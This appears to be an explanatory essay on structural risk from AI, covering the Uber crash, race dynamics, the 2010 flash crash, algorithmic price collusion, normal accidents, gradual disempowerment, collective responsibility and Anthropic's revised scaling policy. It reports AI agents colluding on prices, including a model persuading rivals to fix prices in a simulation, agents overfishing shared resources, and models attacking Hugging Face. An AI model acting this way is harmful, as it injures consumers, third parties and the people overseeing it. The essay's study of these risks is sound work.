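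On the night of the crash, that operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving on public roads, and looked up again about one second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. An investigator who considered only the last human decision would stop here and probably recommend a stricter rule about phones.

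Uber already had such a rule. But it rarely checked its videos of operators, and it had done too little about "automation complacency", people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The NTSB listed these failures as contributing causes, along with Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where there was no crosswalk. It recommended that federal regulators require a safety assessment from every company testing such cars on public roads, not only Uber, and that Arizona require each company to submit a plan for managing the risks when it applies to test.

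The crash fails the one-actor test for a structural risk. An attentive operator would probably have avoided or softened it, and Uber could have kept the second operator on its own. One can still make the weaker claim that the crash had structural causes, meaning that outside pressures made Uber's shortcuts more likely. Evidence about other companies would help to test this. If companies under similar pressure took similar shortcuts, the pressure would explain much of what Uber did, but if most of them did not, Uber's own management would be the better explanation.

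### Five developers

Applied to a future danger, the one-actor test asks whether a change in one person, organisation or system would remove the risk.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that five developers are each building a powerful system. Each has an independent 50 per cent chance of releasing an unsafe one, and a single unsafe release is enough to cause a disaster. The world avoids disaster only if all five releases are safe, which has a probability of 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 3.1 per cent. The risk of disaster is therefore about 96.9 per cent.

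| Situation | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| Five developers, each with a 50% chance of an unsafe release | 96.9% |
| One of the five becomes perfectly careful | 93.8% |
| A rule cuts every developer's chance to 10% | 41.0% |
| The rule cuts four developers' chances to 10%, but the fifth stays at 50% | 67.2% |
| There is only one developer, with a 50% chance | 50% |
| That single developer becomes perfectly careful | 0% |

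If one of the five developers becomes perfectly careful, it can do no more, yet the risk falls by only about three percentage points. A rule that makes all five fairly careful reduces the risk far more. If there is only one developer, however, reforming it removes the risk entirely, and the usual advice to fix the person or the system is right.

The effect of one developer's care depends on what the others do. If the other four are already perfectly careful, the same reform by the last one cuts the risk from 50 per cent to zero, a drop of 50 percentage points instead of three.

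The example is also persuasive largely because each developer poses a high risk. If each had a 1 per cent chance of an unsafe release, the total risk would be 4.9 per cent, and one perfectly careful developer would lower it to 3.9 per cent. The risk would still pass the one-actor test, because some of it would remain, but one developer would remove about a fifth of it. The claim that one agent's behaviour leaves the risk basically unchanged is therefore stronger than the claim that one agent cannot remove it. The stronger claim holds when each developer is very dangerous or when there are many developers. With 100 developers at 1 per cent each, one developer's perfect care lowers the risk only from 63.4 to 63.0 per cent.

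Real developers' failures would not be independent either, so one developer can sometimes do more by sharing what it knows than by acting safely on its own. Suppose all five use the same training method, which has a 50 per cent chance of containing a hidden flaw that would make all their systems unsafe. The risk of disaster is then 50 per cent. If one developer finds the flaw and quietly cancels its own release, the risk does not change, because the other four will release theirs. But if it tells the others and they act on the warning, it could remove the risk altogether.

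### Why both may choose speed

The example so far takes each developer's carelessness as given. A second invented example shows why sensible people might choose it. Two developers compete for a market worth $100 million. If both rush their releases or neither does, they get $50 million each. If only one rushes, it gets $90 million and the other gets $10 million. Every rushed release also costs each developer $20 million on average, because accidents scare customers away from the whole industry.

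In the table, A's result in millions of dollars comes first and B's comes second.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 50, 50 | −10, 70 |
| **A is fast** | 70, −10 | 10, 10 |

If B is careful, A earns $70 million by rushing and $50 million by taking care. If B rushes, A earns $10 million by rushing too and loses $10 million by taking care. A does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both rush and earn $10 million each, although each would earn $50 million if both took care. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither developer wants an accident or has misunderstood the danger. Each rushes partly because its rival bears half the cost of the accidents.

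A fine will change the payoffs in the table, but lecturing developer A about safety won't. If a regulator charged more than $20 million for each rushed release, each developer would do better by taking care, whatever the other did, and neither would have to pay. The rule in the first example could work by changing every developer's payoffs at once.

The incentive to rush also depends on how much of the market goes to the developer that comes first. If rushing won $60 million of the market instead of $90 million, A would earn $40 million by rushing against a careful rival, less than the $50 million from taking care. Taking care would also be better against a rival that rushed. This is why Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask whether a technology makes competition look more winner-take-all. AI could make developers reckless by raising the prize for coming first, even if they were no greedier than before.

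The result follows from the numbers chosen for the table. Real competitors meet repeatedly and can punish each other for cutting corners, and some would accept a smaller profit to avoid hurting people. We would need evidence to know whether competition between AI developers resembles the table.

The problem is harder between countries, because no authority can impose the fine. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former American deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would turn to autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and their speed put it at a disadvantage. If officials in a rival country reason the same way, suspicion of the other is enough for either side to adopt them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think governments could still cooperate, because they share the danger. They cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone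 layer, as cases where countries held off the destabilising effects of a technology, at least for a while.

### A perspective or a separate kind of risk?

If the Uber crash was an accident with structural causes, then "structural" can describe accidents too, not only risks that are neither misuse nor accidents. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* argues that structure is first of all a perspective one can take on any risk, including misuse. A criminal who uses a language model to spread false stories is misusing it. But researchers may have released the model because their careers depend on publishing, and that incentive would also help explain the misuse.

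On this view, asking what share of AI risk is structural makes no sense, because one can examine all of it for structural causes. *Clarifications* recommends asking how important those causes are for a particular risk, or how much changing incentives would reduce it compared with other measures.

Even these better questions do not yield shares that add up to 100 per cent. Suppose that a certain disaster requires both a race that makes developers skip their tests and a flaw that the tests would have caught. The chance of disaster is 10 per cent. Ending the race would cut it to 2 per cent, and a better training method would cut it to 1 per cent. The race then accounts for 80 per cent of the risk and the flaw for 90 per cent, which adds up to 170 per cent. The shares overlap because the disaster requires both causes, so the risk cannot be divided into a structural part and a technical part.

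Krueger claimed that most existential risk from AI is structural. Taken literally, this is the kind of claim that *Clarifications* warns against, although Krueger recommended *Clarifications* as a good primer in the same post. A charitable reading is that changing incentives would reduce the risk more than any measure that left them unchanged. That could be true, but Krueger presented it as an opinion and gave no estimate.

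Krueger pointed out that race dynamics appear even in the stories of doom told by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that a superintelligent machine could kill everyone. In those stories, teams persuade themselves to cut corners when they should know better. This suggests that structural causes are common in people's accounts of catastrophe, but it doesn't show that removing them would prevent one. If making a powerful AI safe is so difficult that a team could fail even without rushing, ending the race would help only if the team used the extra time to solve the problem or decided not to build the AI.

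Krueger's comparison with climate change is helpful up to a point. No single driver or power station causes global warming or could stop it. But the harm from emissions builds up gradually, so a treaty covering most of the world's emissions prevents much of the damage. If one unsafe AI is enough to cause a disaster, an agreement covering most developers may achieve much less. In the example with five developers, one that ignores the rule keeps the risk at 67.2 per cent instead of 41.0.

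Others treat structural risk as a separate kind. Schim van der Loeff, Bassi and colleagues (2019), in *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues*, write that systemic risks stem from neither accidents nor malicious use, and that no individual can be held responsible for them. They imagine an AI that correctly predicts a 20 per cent fall in the maize harvest of a region that grows a tenth of the world's supply. The shortfall is only 2 per cent of world production, but growers who see the forecast may hoard maize, prices may jump, and people far away may go hungry. A powerful country whose own land is deteriorating might even seize land from a neighbour.

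The risk in this story seems to belong to a separate category, because the AI works and nobody needs to misuse it, but it passes the one-actor test only if other companies would soon publish the same forecast. Schim van der Loeff and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, that the forecaster share its predictions only with appropriate people and under specific conditions. If that would prevent the panic, and no other company would soon publish the forecast, one actor can remove the risk.

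Shah and colleagues take a position in between. They list structural risk as a separate area, but they also write that severe harm from AI mistakes is more plausible in military settings, where competitive pressure could lead armed forces to deploy a system despite the risks. They are using competition to explain a mistake, much as *Clarifications* recommends.

Both uses of the word are reasonable as long as writers say which one they mean. The category is convenient for listing dangers that no company can remove alone, but the perspective is more useful for explaining past events, because few have only one kind of cause. *Clarifications*' main author later doubted the value of both, commenting that the abstraction was mostly confusing and that it was unclear what it meant for a harm to be "mostly" due to incentives.

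### Are structures anything more than people's choices?

One might object that incentives and markets do not act. Uber's managers decided to put one person in each car, and Arizona's officials decided not to ask for a safety plan. On this view, if we listed every decision that led to the crash, there would be no separate "structure" left to blame.

This is true, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe don't need to deny it. The table with two developers contains only two choices and their results. A structural explanation describes how choices depend on each other, which a list of separate decisions leaves out. Knowing that A chose speed doesn't tell us whether replacing A's managers would help. The table shows that it wouldn't if the new managers had the same aims, because they would face the same possible results and rush too. This doesn't settle whether A's managers are less to blame.

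A structural explanation can also lead investigators to people who were far from the harm. The NTSB found that some of them worked in Arizona's transport department and in the federal agency that regulates cars. Their decisions set the conditions for every company that tested in Arizona.

But this raises a problem for the one-actor test, because a regulator is an actor too. If a single agency can impose the rule in the example with five developers, a change in one organisation cuts the risk from 96.9 to 41.0 per cent. A perfect rule would remove the risk, which would then no longer count as structural. Even one person may be enough. Arizona's governor ordered Uber to suspend its self-driving tests in the state eight days after the crash, and he could have done so the day before it.

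The best solution is to apply the test only to the actors whose interaction creates the risk, and to treat the rules they work under as fixed. A risk is then structural if no developer can remove it under the present rules, even if a legislature could remove it by changing them. This also explains why the same kind of competition is more dangerous between countries, where there may be nobody to change the rules.

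The objection is still a good defence against vagueness. Almost everything people do has some incentive behind it, so "competition made them do it" can explain any shortcut after the event. A useful structural explanation names the incentive, the people it affects and the change that would weaken it. In Arizona in 2018, any company could test a self-driving car with one operator and no approved safety plan. A company that did so could put more cars on the road than a rival with two people in each. A regulator can act on that by requiring a safety plan from every company.

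## Is there evidence of harm that nobody chose?

The examples of the five developers and the two competitors show how sensible choices could add up to harm, but their numbers are invented. Real evidence would be a case in which each part of a system worked as designed, people were harmed, and no participant intended it. Researchers may observe such a case in the world, simulate it with computer programs, or only argue that it could happen.

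Someone may still be to blame in a case that meets this standard. A part can work as designed and still be badly designed, and people may know that a harm is likely without intending it.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour, with no news to explain it. CNNMoney (2010) reported that the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing about $1 trillion in market value. Most trading programs at the time followed fixed rules and were much simpler than today's AI, but they reacted to each other faster than people could follow.

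Staff at two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated and published the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) quote it at length in *The Flash Crash* and add their own analysis of the trades.

Buyers were already scarce that day. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual-fund company began to sell 75,000 "E-mini" contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of an E-mini follows the S&P 500 share index, so selling them would protect the company if its shares lost value. Its selling program was set to sell at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

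On a quiet day, such a rule spreads a large sale over time. But volume is a poor guide to how many people want to buy. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, so the program places orders to sell 900. If fast traders pass the same contracts among themselves and volume rises to 80,000, the program places orders to sell 7,200, although no new investor has arrived. During the crash, volume per minute was nearly eight times what it had been earlier in the day.

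Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders, whose programs trade in fractions of a second, did not cause the crash but made it worse. When only a few offers to buy remained at the best price, these programs sold to those buyers first. This pushed the price down and left slower traders with a worse deal.

By 2:45:28 the E-mini had fallen 5.1 per cent, and offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1 per cent of their level at the start of the day. The exchange's automatic safeguard then paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and rose 6.4 per cent over the next 23 minutes, but some individual shares were still falling. In about 20 minutes, people and programs made over 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, fell from about $40 to one cent. The exchanges later cancelled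 these trades, but an investor who had sold at half the usual price had to accept the loss.

The crash is good observed evidence of harm that nobody chose. The selling company wanted to protect its investments, and the exchange called the company's orders legitimate and consistent with market practice in a reply quoted by Misunderstood Finance (2010). Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit" and called for more automatic pauses. Still, a price limit in the selling company's program might have prevented the crash that afternoon. By the one-actor test, the structural part was the market's fragility, since another large order could have set off a crash on another day.

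### How the crash became one man's crime

Five years later, the US Justice Department charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader from west London, with helping to spark the crash, according to Fortune's *U.K. trader charged with role in sparking the 2010 ‘flash crash’* (2015). Sarao had been "spoofing", which means placing orders one intends to cancel, so that other traders misjudge supply or demand. On the day of the crash, his program placed about $200 million of sell orders, more than a fifth of all orders in the period, and changed them thousands of times before he cancelled them, Fortune (2016) reported.

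Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. In a related civil case, he also admitted manipulating the E-mini on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010, the day of the flash crash (CFTC, 2016). Manipulating the market that day does not mean he caused the crash, and a defendant who settles has reasons to concede disputed points. When a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) said only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash.

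Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) had already tested the accusation in *The Flash Crash*. They examined every outstanding offer to buy or sell the E-mini, millisecond by millisecond. Sarao's orders were far from the current price, and on the days they sampled, large imbalances between buy and sell orders at that distance had little or no relationship to later prices. They thought it highly unlikely that he caused the crash, and argued that even if it would not have happened without him, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it. Their data fitted the official account. However, they could not rule out that some trading programs had reacted to the distant orders, and their draft appeared before he pleaded guilty.

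Blaming one person does not remove the system-level problem. If $200 million of orders could help to wipe out $1 trillion, the market was alarmingly fragile, as Aldrich and colleagues also point out. Sarao deserved punishment for spoofing, but punishing him did nothing to protect the market from the next large honest order. Automatic pauses could help against both spoofing and large honest orders.

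### Petrol prices in Germany

The crash was over in half an hour, but pricing software may do a smaller harm that lasts for years. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied petrol stations in Germany, where such software became widely available in 2017. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), described the work in a shorter article with the same main title. The software learns from data on sales, costs and rivals' prices, and its makers say that most customers let it set prices without human intervention.

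Petrol stations do not announce that they use pricing software, so the researchers inferred which ones did from Germany's public price records. They looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its prices, how fast it responded to rivals, and how it responded to crude oil prices and local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if the sharpest changes in at least two of these four behaviours came within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

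Adopters may have differed from other stations in ways that affect profits, such as better management. To account for this, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a sign that its headquarters was encouraging adoption. This works only if headquarters wasn't also raising profits in other ways at the same time. They estimated that adoption raised margins, the difference between a station's price and its costs, by roughly 15 per cent.

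Stations with no local competitor gained nothing from the software. Where there were two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it. Clark and Ershov put that rise at almost 40 per cent compared with areas where no station had adopted it, while an announcement of a 2024 talk by Ershov gives 30 per cent (MSI, 2024). If the software had merely predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too. In areas where every station had adopted it, stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match a price rise. A station that cuts its price then wins few extra customers, so it has less reason to cut.

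Suppose a station earns 8 cents on each litre. A 40 per cent increase in that margin adds 3.2 cents per litre, or €1.60 for a 50-litre tank. That is a small sum, but every driver who fills up in the area pays it.

It is less certain that nobody chose this harm. Each station presumably wanted higher profits, which the makers of pricing software advertise. The stations may not have intended to weaken competition, but the researchers could not see which programs they used or how the programs worked. If rivals bought the same program, its maker may have known that it would keep prices up. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any company involved.

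The result also matters for the one-actor test. If margins rise only where every station has adopted the software, one station that stopped using it might restore competition in its area. But it has no reason to stop, because it would lose profits too.

### What pricing programs learn in simulations

A simulation can show whether programs learn such behaviour without anyone's instruction. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had programs set prices for competing companies in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, a method that estimates how much profit each price will bring in the long run and corrects the estimate after every round:

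new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next round)

Here α is how much one round changes the estimate, and δ is how much future profit counts. Suppose α is 0.1, δ is 0.95, the old estimate and the best next estimate are both 100, and the profit is 8. The new estimate is then 90 + 0.1 × (8 + 95), or 100.3. The formula has no term for cooperation or for the other companies' profits.

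The programs still consistently learned, without communicating, to charge more than they would under normal competition. If one cut its price, the others punished it with low prices, then gradually returned to high ones. The result held when the researchers varied costs, demand and the number of companies.

An invented example shows why quick punishment deters price cuts. Two sellers earn 10 each per round at a high price and 6 each at a competitive one. A seller that undercuts its rival earns 14 per round until the rival responds and 6 per round afterwards. Over four rounds, keeping the high price earns 40. Undercutting earns 48 if the rival takes three rounds to respond, but only 32 if it responds after one. Software that reacts quickly therefore makes price cuts less attractive, even if the sellers haven't agreed to anything.

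*Artificial Collusion*, a critique in *Management Science*, casts doubt on whether companies' pricing programs would learn to collude in practice. It finds that Q-learning reaches collusive strategies too slowly to matter to a company, and that the simulations assume competitors are committed to the same algorithm. If learning took 500,000 rounds, a shop that changed its prices daily would need nearly 1,400 years, and one that changed them every minute would need about 347 days. A company could train its program in a simulation first, but the program would then have learned to deal with a simulated rival, not the real one.

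Language models can skip most of this learning. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had agents based on such models set prices for competing companies. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions substantially affected how high the prices went. A company could therefore weaken competition by accident through the wording it chooses, but the same sensitivity makes it hard to predict what agents will do outside the experiment.

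In a more recent test, reported by the AI testing company Andon Labs in February 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 ran a simulated vending-machine business against other agents. Told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, it persuaded its competitors to fix prices, which is closer to an ordinary cartel. This is weaker evidence of harm that no participant intended, because the system itself proposed the price-fixing, even though no person had ordered it.

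Sharing a resource poses a similar problem. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Giorgio Piatti and colleagues put five agents around a simulated lake that held up to 100 tonnes of fish. The fish left each month doubled, up to that limit, so each agent could take 10 tonnes from a full lake and it would refill by the next month. Most of the models tested took too much and emptied the lake, although no agent gained from that. Across this test and two similar ones, involving a shared pasture and pollution, even the best model kept the resource from collapsing in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. The agents did better when they could talk, and when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone did the same.

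Newer models may manage the lake better than the 2024 models did. All these agents could damage only a simulated economy, unlike the models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Normal accidents and missing controls

Safety researchers studied such failures long before language models existed. The sociologist Charles Perrow set out one theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. He classified systems by their interactions and their coupling. Interactions are complex if a system's parts affect each other in ways operators do not expect or cannot see. Coupling is tight if one event follows another so quickly that there is little time or slack to stop a failure from spreading.

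Perrow thought that some serious accidents were inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, such as nuclear plants, however careful the staff were. He called these accidents "normal" because the system's structure produces them, not because they are frequent. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A mistake in one university department rarely brings down the others because a university, though complex, is loosely coupled. Perrow also warned that extra safety devices can add new interactions.

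The market of 6 May 2010 fits this description. No trader could see how the other programs worked, and falling prices spread from futures to shares within minutes. The five-second pause loosened the coupling. But the theory is hard to refute, because after an accident investigators can nearly always find an interaction nobody had noticed.

The engineer Nancy Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. Whatever keeps a system within safe limits needs the power to act, an accurate picture of the system, and feedback on the effects of its actions. These controls extend from the machine and its operator up to managers, regulators and legislators. Accidents happen when a control at any level is missing, mistaken or too late. The selling program on 6 May had feedback about volume but none about price. In the hospital example, the agent could not tell a live database from an old copy, and no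 regulator knew that all the hospitals had dropped their checks.

Perrow's theory leads people to ask whether a system is too dangerous to run at all, while Leveson's leads them to ask which control is missing. Leveson's question is more useful to an engineer, though it can encourage people to believe that one more control will always be enough.

### Safe parts and unsafe systems

Both theories inform *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a study of what AI developers could learn from past disasters. AUC is a common score for how well a model sorts cases, and the title adapts that of Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), which attacked the car industry's habit of blaming drivers. Kroll and colleagues argue that developers test a model for bias, robustness or harmful answers and then treat a good score as proof of safety. But the score describes one component, and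 harm depends on how people, organisations and machines use that component together.

One example is a program that helped decide which American patients received extra care. It used the cost of patients' health care to measure how ill they were. Because of inequalities in American society, Black patients had much lower costs than other patients with equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated their needs. The developers had explicitly worried about bias. The harm was observed in practice, although nobody intended it and no part of the program malfunctioned. It was not a structural risk, since the developers could have chosen a better measure.

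Another example is less convincing. In 2024 a faulty update to security software crashed computers around the world. The cause was a defective component, although the damage spread so far because many organisations relied on the same product. Kroll and colleagues say it affected "a large fraction of the world's computers", but Microsoft estimated 8.5 million, less than 1 per cent of those running Windows.

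Their most important finding is that people often knew about the hazards beforehand. Engineers warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in the cold. Silicon Valley Bank's own test showed that rising interest rates could hurt it, and its risk department responded by changing the model's assumptions. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later. Nobody wanted these disasters, but some people decided to run the risk, and the phrase "harm that nobody chose" can hide that decision.

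Kroll and colleagues trace these decisions to pressures including constant rush, rewards for growth and a dislike of bad news. Because they start from disasters and look back, they cannot tell how much each pressure raises the risk. Many companies rush and never have a catastrophe. To measure this, researchers would have to compare organisations that had disasters with similar ones that did not.

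They also describe a control that can withstand commercial pressure. Some technology companies decide in advance how much downtime they will tolerate, and delay new features once they exceed it. A target of 99.9 per cent availability allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Managers can overrule the limit, but company culture discourages them from doing so. The method works partly because a company loses money when its service fails, so it would need outside help where the harm falls on other people.

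### Losing control by degrees

Kroll and colleagues reject speculation about catastrophe from hypothetical future AI, because they think it draws attention away from how harm arises in real systems. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues apply system-level reasoning to exactly that possibility in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which Krueger co-wrote. Their argument can be put in five steps:

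1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
2. As AI gets better and cheaper, organisations that replace people with it outcompete those that don't.
3. People then lose bargaining power. A strike is no threat to a company without workers, and a government that taxes AI companies instead of wages has less reason to please its citizens.
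4. Losses in one area spread to others. Companies with fewer human workers may use their wealth to influence laws, for example, and the new laws may speed up the replacement.
5. In the end people may be unable to regain control, even if these systems no longer meet their basic needs.

In this scenario, the outcome can occur without any AI rebelling or anyone wanting it. Each replacement may even benefit the person who decides on it.

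One objection is that people could lose their jobs but still own the companies. Their shares would give them income and influence, and they could instruct the AI systems that manage their money. But ownership depends on governments enforcing it, and the argument includes reasons they might stop. People who own almost nothing would also get little income or influence this way.

A more hopeful objection is that AI systems that faithfully serve their users would warn them of the danger and help them agree on limits. This might work, but a system that faithfully serves one company will also help it compete, and the two competitors in the earlier example both rushed even though they understood the danger.

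Critics can also point out that societies look after many people who do no paid work, such as pensioners. But most pensioners can vote and have relatives who work, so their treatment is weak evidence about a world in which almost nobody's work is needed.

*Gradual Disempowerment* makes a coherent case that such a loss of control is possible, but it has not shown how likely the loss is, how fast it would happen or when it would become irreversible. Countries that live on oil revenue are often cited as a precedent for the third step, because their rulers depend less on taxing citizens. But Norway has a lot of oil and remains a democracy, which suggests that strong institutions can stop the process.

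Other arguments make weaker claims. Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, describes a loop in which organisations take advice from language models on problems so hard that errors are difficult to notice. The organisations then trust the models too much, check them less and use them more. He calls this misuse, although the users mean no harm. Researchers could test for the loop by planting errors in the advice and measuring how many people notice them over several months. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, hypothesise that existing AI could make other catastrophes more likely, for instance by worsening rivalry between nuclear powers.

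### From markets to catastrophe

The table grades the main cases and adds what limited the harm in each, which matters most for claims about catastrophe.

| Case | Grade | Harm | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash of 6 May 2010 | Observed | About $1 trillion in value lost for minutes | A trading pause, returning buyers and cancelled trades |
| German petrol stations | Observed, with adoption inferred | Margins up by about 15 per cent on average | Any station that does not adopt, at least locally |
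| Pricing and fishing agents | Simulated | None outside the experiment | The researchers end the run |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Argued | Permanent loss of human control | Possibly nothing, once it has gone far enough |

The market cases are good evidence that programs can jointly produce a result their users did not want, even if each program works as it should. But the crash was brief, because a single exchange could halt trading in the E-mini and investors who still thought the shares valuable came back to buy. No equivalent authority could pause an arms race or the automation of an economy. This is a reason to worry more about those cases, but it also makes the crash a poor guide to how they would develop.

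The petrol station case is a closer parallel to gradual disempowerment. The change was slow, the stations that adopted the software profited, and researchers took years to detect the change even with unusually detailed public data. Similar harm could go unnoticed where such data do not exist. But paying a few cents more for a litre of petrol is very far from losing political control, and voters can still ask for a law against the software.

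Market crashes are therefore much stronger evidence that harm of this kind is possible than that it will grow into a catastrophe. Evidence about the steps between such harm and a catastrophe would be more useful than another example of a crash. Researchers could study whether governments respond less to their citizens as taxes on wages bring in a smaller share of revenue, or whether companies that regret replacing their staff with AI can reverse the decision.

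## Does blaming the system excuse developers too?

If the word "misuse" can shift blame from a developer to its users, the word "structural" might shift it from the developer to the market. Rohin Shah raised this objection in his 2023 reply to Krueger. He wrote that when a company's product fails, "accident" sounds to him much more like an accusation than "structural", which suggested to him that no specific person or organisation had done wrong. People call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX accidents, for example, and they blame Boeing.

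The two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. In each, flight-control software that relied on a single faulty sensor kept pushing the aircraft's nose down. A US House committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had been under great financial pressure to compete with Airbus's A320neo. The crashes therefore had structural causes, much like the Uber crash in Tempe. But Boeing could have made the software compare the aircraft's two sensors, as it did afterwards, and few people think competition from Airbus excuses the company for not doing so earlier.

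Krueger answered that Shah had a good point. He still thought "structural risk" was often the better description of reality, though he could see a rhetorical case against it. He feared that without the term, people would ask only for more careful developers and overlook the incentives that discourage care.

Shah was concerned with whom people would blame, and Krueger with what they would try to fix. The two positions are compatible, since one can hold Boeing responsible for the software and also want regulators to inspect such software more strictly. But Krueger objected to "accident" because it absolves developers, and he did not explain why "structural" would not absolve them too. Whether it does depends on what one participant owes when many people together cause a harm, which philosophers have debated for decades.

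### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands" in 1980. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson preferred to judge officials individually. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that person may have known little about the decision, and he rejected blaming the whole organisation, because that ignores the difference between those who pushed for the decision and those who objected. He did not think officials could generally escape responsibility by saying that somebody else would have done the same job.

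Derek Parfit discussed an extreme version of that excuse in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each shooter can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it makes no difference by itself. If two developers release unsafe systems on the same day, and either system alone would cause a disaster, neither developer can excuse itself by saying that the other's system would have caused one anyway.

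Shelly Kagan argued in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) that people who think their acts make no difference have often miscalculated. Suppose a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25. Most purchases change nothing, but every twenty-fifth leads him to order another crate. A shopper who doesn't know whether her purchase will be the twenty-fifth has a 1 in 25 chance of causing the deaths of 25 chickens, or one death on average. Similarly, in the example with five developers, one developer's perfect care lowered the risk by only about three percentage points, but if the disaster would kill a million people, that reduction saves about 31,000 lives on average.

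Julia Nefsky replied to Kagan that some collective harms have no single act that tips the balance, so the calculation does not always work. In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), she proposed another reason to act. An act can help prevent a harm if the act could be part of what prevents it and the harm might happen partly because too few people act that way. A signature on a petition can help in this sense even if the petition would have succeeded without it.

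In the hospital example, if one hospital had kept its checks, it might have made no difference to patients elsewhere. But a hospital that dropped its checks took part in a practice that made the region's records unsafe, and also made it harder for other hospitals to keep their own checks.

Even a hospital that could not keep its checks unless others did could have asked the regulator to require them everywhere. The philosopher Iris Marion Young thought that people who take part in an unjust structure share a responsibility to change it together, even if they have broken no rule and deserve no blame. She thought people with more power over the structure had more of this responsibility. Her best-known example was the global clothing industry. A leading AI developer has far more power over its industry than a single shopper has over that one, because it is one of only a handful of companies.

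### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards would keep the risks below acceptable levels. Anthropic gave up that commitment in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February.

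Anthropic attributed the change to "a collective action problem", because the overall risk depends on several developers. It argued that if one paused and the rest went ahead, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advanced, while the more careful ones could no longer do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments did not seem to make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports.

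The new policy commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, such as one that could fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will wait until its own are at least as good. But it does not promise to wait if a careless rival is close behind. Commercial pressure is greatest in that situation, so a promise would matter most there.

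How much this changed is disputed. Holden Karnofsky, who defended the new version in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), wrote that Anthropic had always warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The old pledge was therefore not strictly unconditional, though Karnofsky acknowledged that people could easily get the impression that the company was binding itself. One commenter on his post thought it would be odd if an earlier promise to delay "if needed" had meant only if other groups delayed too. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic abandoned commitments, including one not to go ahead when that would be dangerous.

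Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons for the change other than competition. It had found that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and it thought the political climate had turned against regulation. It also doubted that any company could meet the strictest requirements alone. For example, it cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". But being unable to protect a dangerous model is normally a reason not to build it. It is a reason to relax the policy only if rivals would build something just as dangerous anyway, so the case for the change depends heavily on the claim about competitors.

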